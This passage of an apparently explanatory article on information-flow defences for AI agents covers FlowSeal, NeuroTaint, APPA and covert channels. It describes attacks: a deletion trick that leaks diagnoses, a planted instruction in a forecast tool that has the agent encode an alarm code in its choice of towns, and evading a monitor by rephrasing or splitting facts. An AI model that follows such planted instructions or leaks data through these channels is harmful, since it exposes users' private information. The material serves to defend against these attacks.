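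The comparison tracker, a simpler one modelled on FIDES, looks for a path from an outside source to a sensitive tool. It raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 flows. The false alarms illustrate overblocking well, because the tracker flagged more than half of the harmless scenarios. The misses are less informative, because a host program that labels the whole conversation marks every later call and so wouldn't miss a flow within one session. Also, 40 of the 92 misses come from four frameworks in which the tracker flagged nothing, which suggests that it wasn't working there.

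Cai and colleagues also wrote the test set themselves and ran most of it on GPT-4.1 mini, an older model. More importantly, NeuroTaint examines logs after the agent has finished, so it can help trace a leak but can't prevent it. Using it to block leaks would be risky even if it were fast enough, because an attacker could keep rephrasing the text until NeuroTaint missed it.

A fixed plan avoids some of this guesswork because ordinary software can determine from the plan which steps depend on private data, as Girrens and Wang's checker for SPA does.

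### FlowSeal: a second model for unclear cases

An outsider can sometimes obtain private data without injecting instructions or getting the assistant to copy the data. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who wants to know her ex-husband Mark's diagnoses, which Jane's assistant has. Emily shares a page that lists real and invented diagnoses and asks the assistant to delete the wrong ones. The assistant writes nothing private, but the diagnoses left on the page are the real ones. This attack revealed 75.6% of the sensitive items against an agent prompted to get consent before sharing anything.

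Their system, FlowSeal, checks every outgoing call in software outside the agent's model:

1. If the data's owner has approved the destination, the call runs. If the owner has blocked it, the call fails.
2. For any other destination, FlowSeal looks up which protected records the recipient may not see. If there are none, the call runs.
3. Otherwise, a separate model receives those records and the proposed text, without the conversation, and answers either "safe" or "blocked".

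Shim and colleagues prove that no text derived from a protected record reaches an unapproved destination unless the separate model wrongly outputs "safe". FlowSeal let through 0 to 3.3% of the sensitive items across eight kinds of attack. The figure for the deletion trick was 2.3%. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% of the best prompt-based defence. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion trick revealed 34.7% of the items when a checker's output was only advisory, and none when FlowSeal could block the call.

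The proof's exception covers a lot, as the researchers found when they replaced the checking model with a fixed answer:

| Checking model | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

(The leaks came from another attack, in which the stranger asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document.) All the recipients in this test were unknown to FlowSeal and the data's owners ignored requests for permission, so the agent could do nothing useful without the model's judgement. In that situation, the guarantee is effectively only as reliable as a classifier. The checking model doesn't see the conversation, which makes it harder to mislead, but an attacker may still influence the proposed text it reads. Shim and colleagues also suggest that someone could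 split one fact across several harmless-looking messages.

FlowSeal overblocks too. In a test where the owners were willing to consent, it released only 32.7% of the data it should have, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the prompt-based defences. With FlowSeal, the agent was less likely to ask for consent. FlowSeal also protects only records that somebody has registered, and one health detail leaked because nobody had registered it.

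The researchers assume that the tools are honest and exclude prompt injection, partly because newer models resist it better. Their results therefore apply to a correspondent who uses persuasion. They don't show how well FlowSeal would work against text planted in a forecast, or against a tool that adds its own recipient.

### A four-digit code in 14 choices

Private data can leak through an agent's choice between permitted actions, even if the check on content is perfect. Suppose a family's files contain the four-digit code of the house alarm. The family has made an exception that always lets the agent ask the forecast service about either of two towns, whatever it has read, because neither name is private. The service's maker plants an instruction telling the agent to write the code in binary, then ask about the first town for each 0 and the second for each 1.

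A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, and identifying one of them takes

log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits.

With two towns to choose from, each request conveys one bit. Sending a four-digit code takes 14 requests, which can distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384 codes, because 13 can distinguish only 2¹³ = 8,192 of the 10,000 possibilities. The code 4071 becomes 00111111100111. The maker reads the code from the order of the requests, even though every request names a permitted town. With eight towns, each request conveys three bits, so five requests are enough.

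APPA's branches can leak in the same way. A branch can read the code and return a yes or no, which is a permitted form, and 14 such answers are enough to reveal the code if the operator's policy releases them as public. *APPA* warns that checking an answer's form does not declassify the answer.

*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, lists similar channels. An agent can signal through the time between calls, the length of a permitted output, whether it makes a call at all, or which of several acceptable wordings it uses. The design sends outside requests in batches at fixed times, pads outputs to standard sizes and restricts sensitive outputs to templates. These measures are meant to make the channels slow and easy to monitor, and the paper doesn't claim that they close them.

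This is Lampson's fallback, which limits a channel's capacity instead of closing it. It became part of official practice in the United States, where a guide in *The Rainbow Books*, a series on secure computer systems, showed developers how to estimate a covert channel's capacity and what to do about it.

A speed limit only delays the leak of a lasting secret. If the agent may make three forecast requests a day, the alarm code gets out in five days. Even if the code changed every four days, 12 bits would leak before each change, which narrows 10,000 codes to two or three. The host program would have to limit the total number of choices the agent makes after reading the code. Lampson thought restricting the form of a bill could reduce its capacity to "a few bits or tens of bits", and the alarm code fits within that range.

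### Who writes the labels and allows the exceptions

Someone has to decide whether a town name is harmless, whether a weekday from a web page may count as trusted, and who may read each file. APPA leaves these decisions to the operator, who declares what each tool reads and does. FlowSeal can take some labels from existing information, such as a document's list of permitted readers, and asks the data's owner about exceptions. A family would probably keep the product's default settings.

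*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats both exceptions and how finely to label data as open problems for agents. The model mixes its sources, so separate labels for each passage may not match what influenced the output. One suggestion in the paper is to replace firm labels with estimates of how much an output reveals about each input. Such estimates could make refusals rarer, but a host program would then need a rule for how much an output may reveal.

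APPA keeps each exception narrow. An approval covers one call with its exact arguments and doesn't change the conversation's label. The approver can be a fixed rule, a person or another model, and the operator sets in advance what each may approve. An injected agent can't forge or reuse an approval, but it can still request one and make the request look reasonable, so the protection depends on how carefully the approver checks requests.

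The proof assumes that tools are labeled correctly, so a wrong label undermines the guarantee even though the proof remains valid. Suppose the bank offers a tool that fetches the family's statement and mails it in one call, but the developer declares only that it sends mail. The conversation contains nothing private yet, so the host program allows the call, and the tool mails the statement before returning any result. If the developer had also declared the read, APPA would have added the statement's label before the call ran and refused the call.

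A missing label is safer than a wrong one, because APPA refuses a sensitive call that depends on unlabelled data until a registered rule determines the label. It has no such safeguard against a carelessly chosen label. People are also more likely to notice labels that are too strict, because those cause refusals, while labels that are too loose cause no trouble until someone else has the data.

### Measuring whether the cost is acceptable

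The published tests mostly use short, simulated tasks with labels written by the researchers. A better test would have one group of ordinary users work with flow control for several weeks while another group used the same model without it. It would measure how many calls the system refused that the user wanted, how long people spent on approvals, and how often they approved harmful calls that the researchers had planted. Someone other than the tools' developers would check a sample of the labels.

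Searching outgoing text for secrets would miss the forecast trick. The researchers could instead plant a random four-digit code in each user's files and have attackers who know the rules guess it. Without a leak, the attackers would be right about once in 10,000 guesses. A success rate clearly above that would reveal a leak, whichever channel they had used.

Whether preventing leaks justifies the failed tasks depends on how much a leak would harm the user. On Bench-Corp, APPA completed about 18 fewer tasks per 1,000 than the same software with its rules left open. If it prevented one leak in those 1,000 tasks, it would suit anyone who considers that leak worse than 18 failed tasks. On AgentThreatBench, it completed about 192 fewer tasks per 1,000 than an unprotected agent. Few families would accept that loss to protect a shopping list, but a hospital might well accept it to protect patient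 records.
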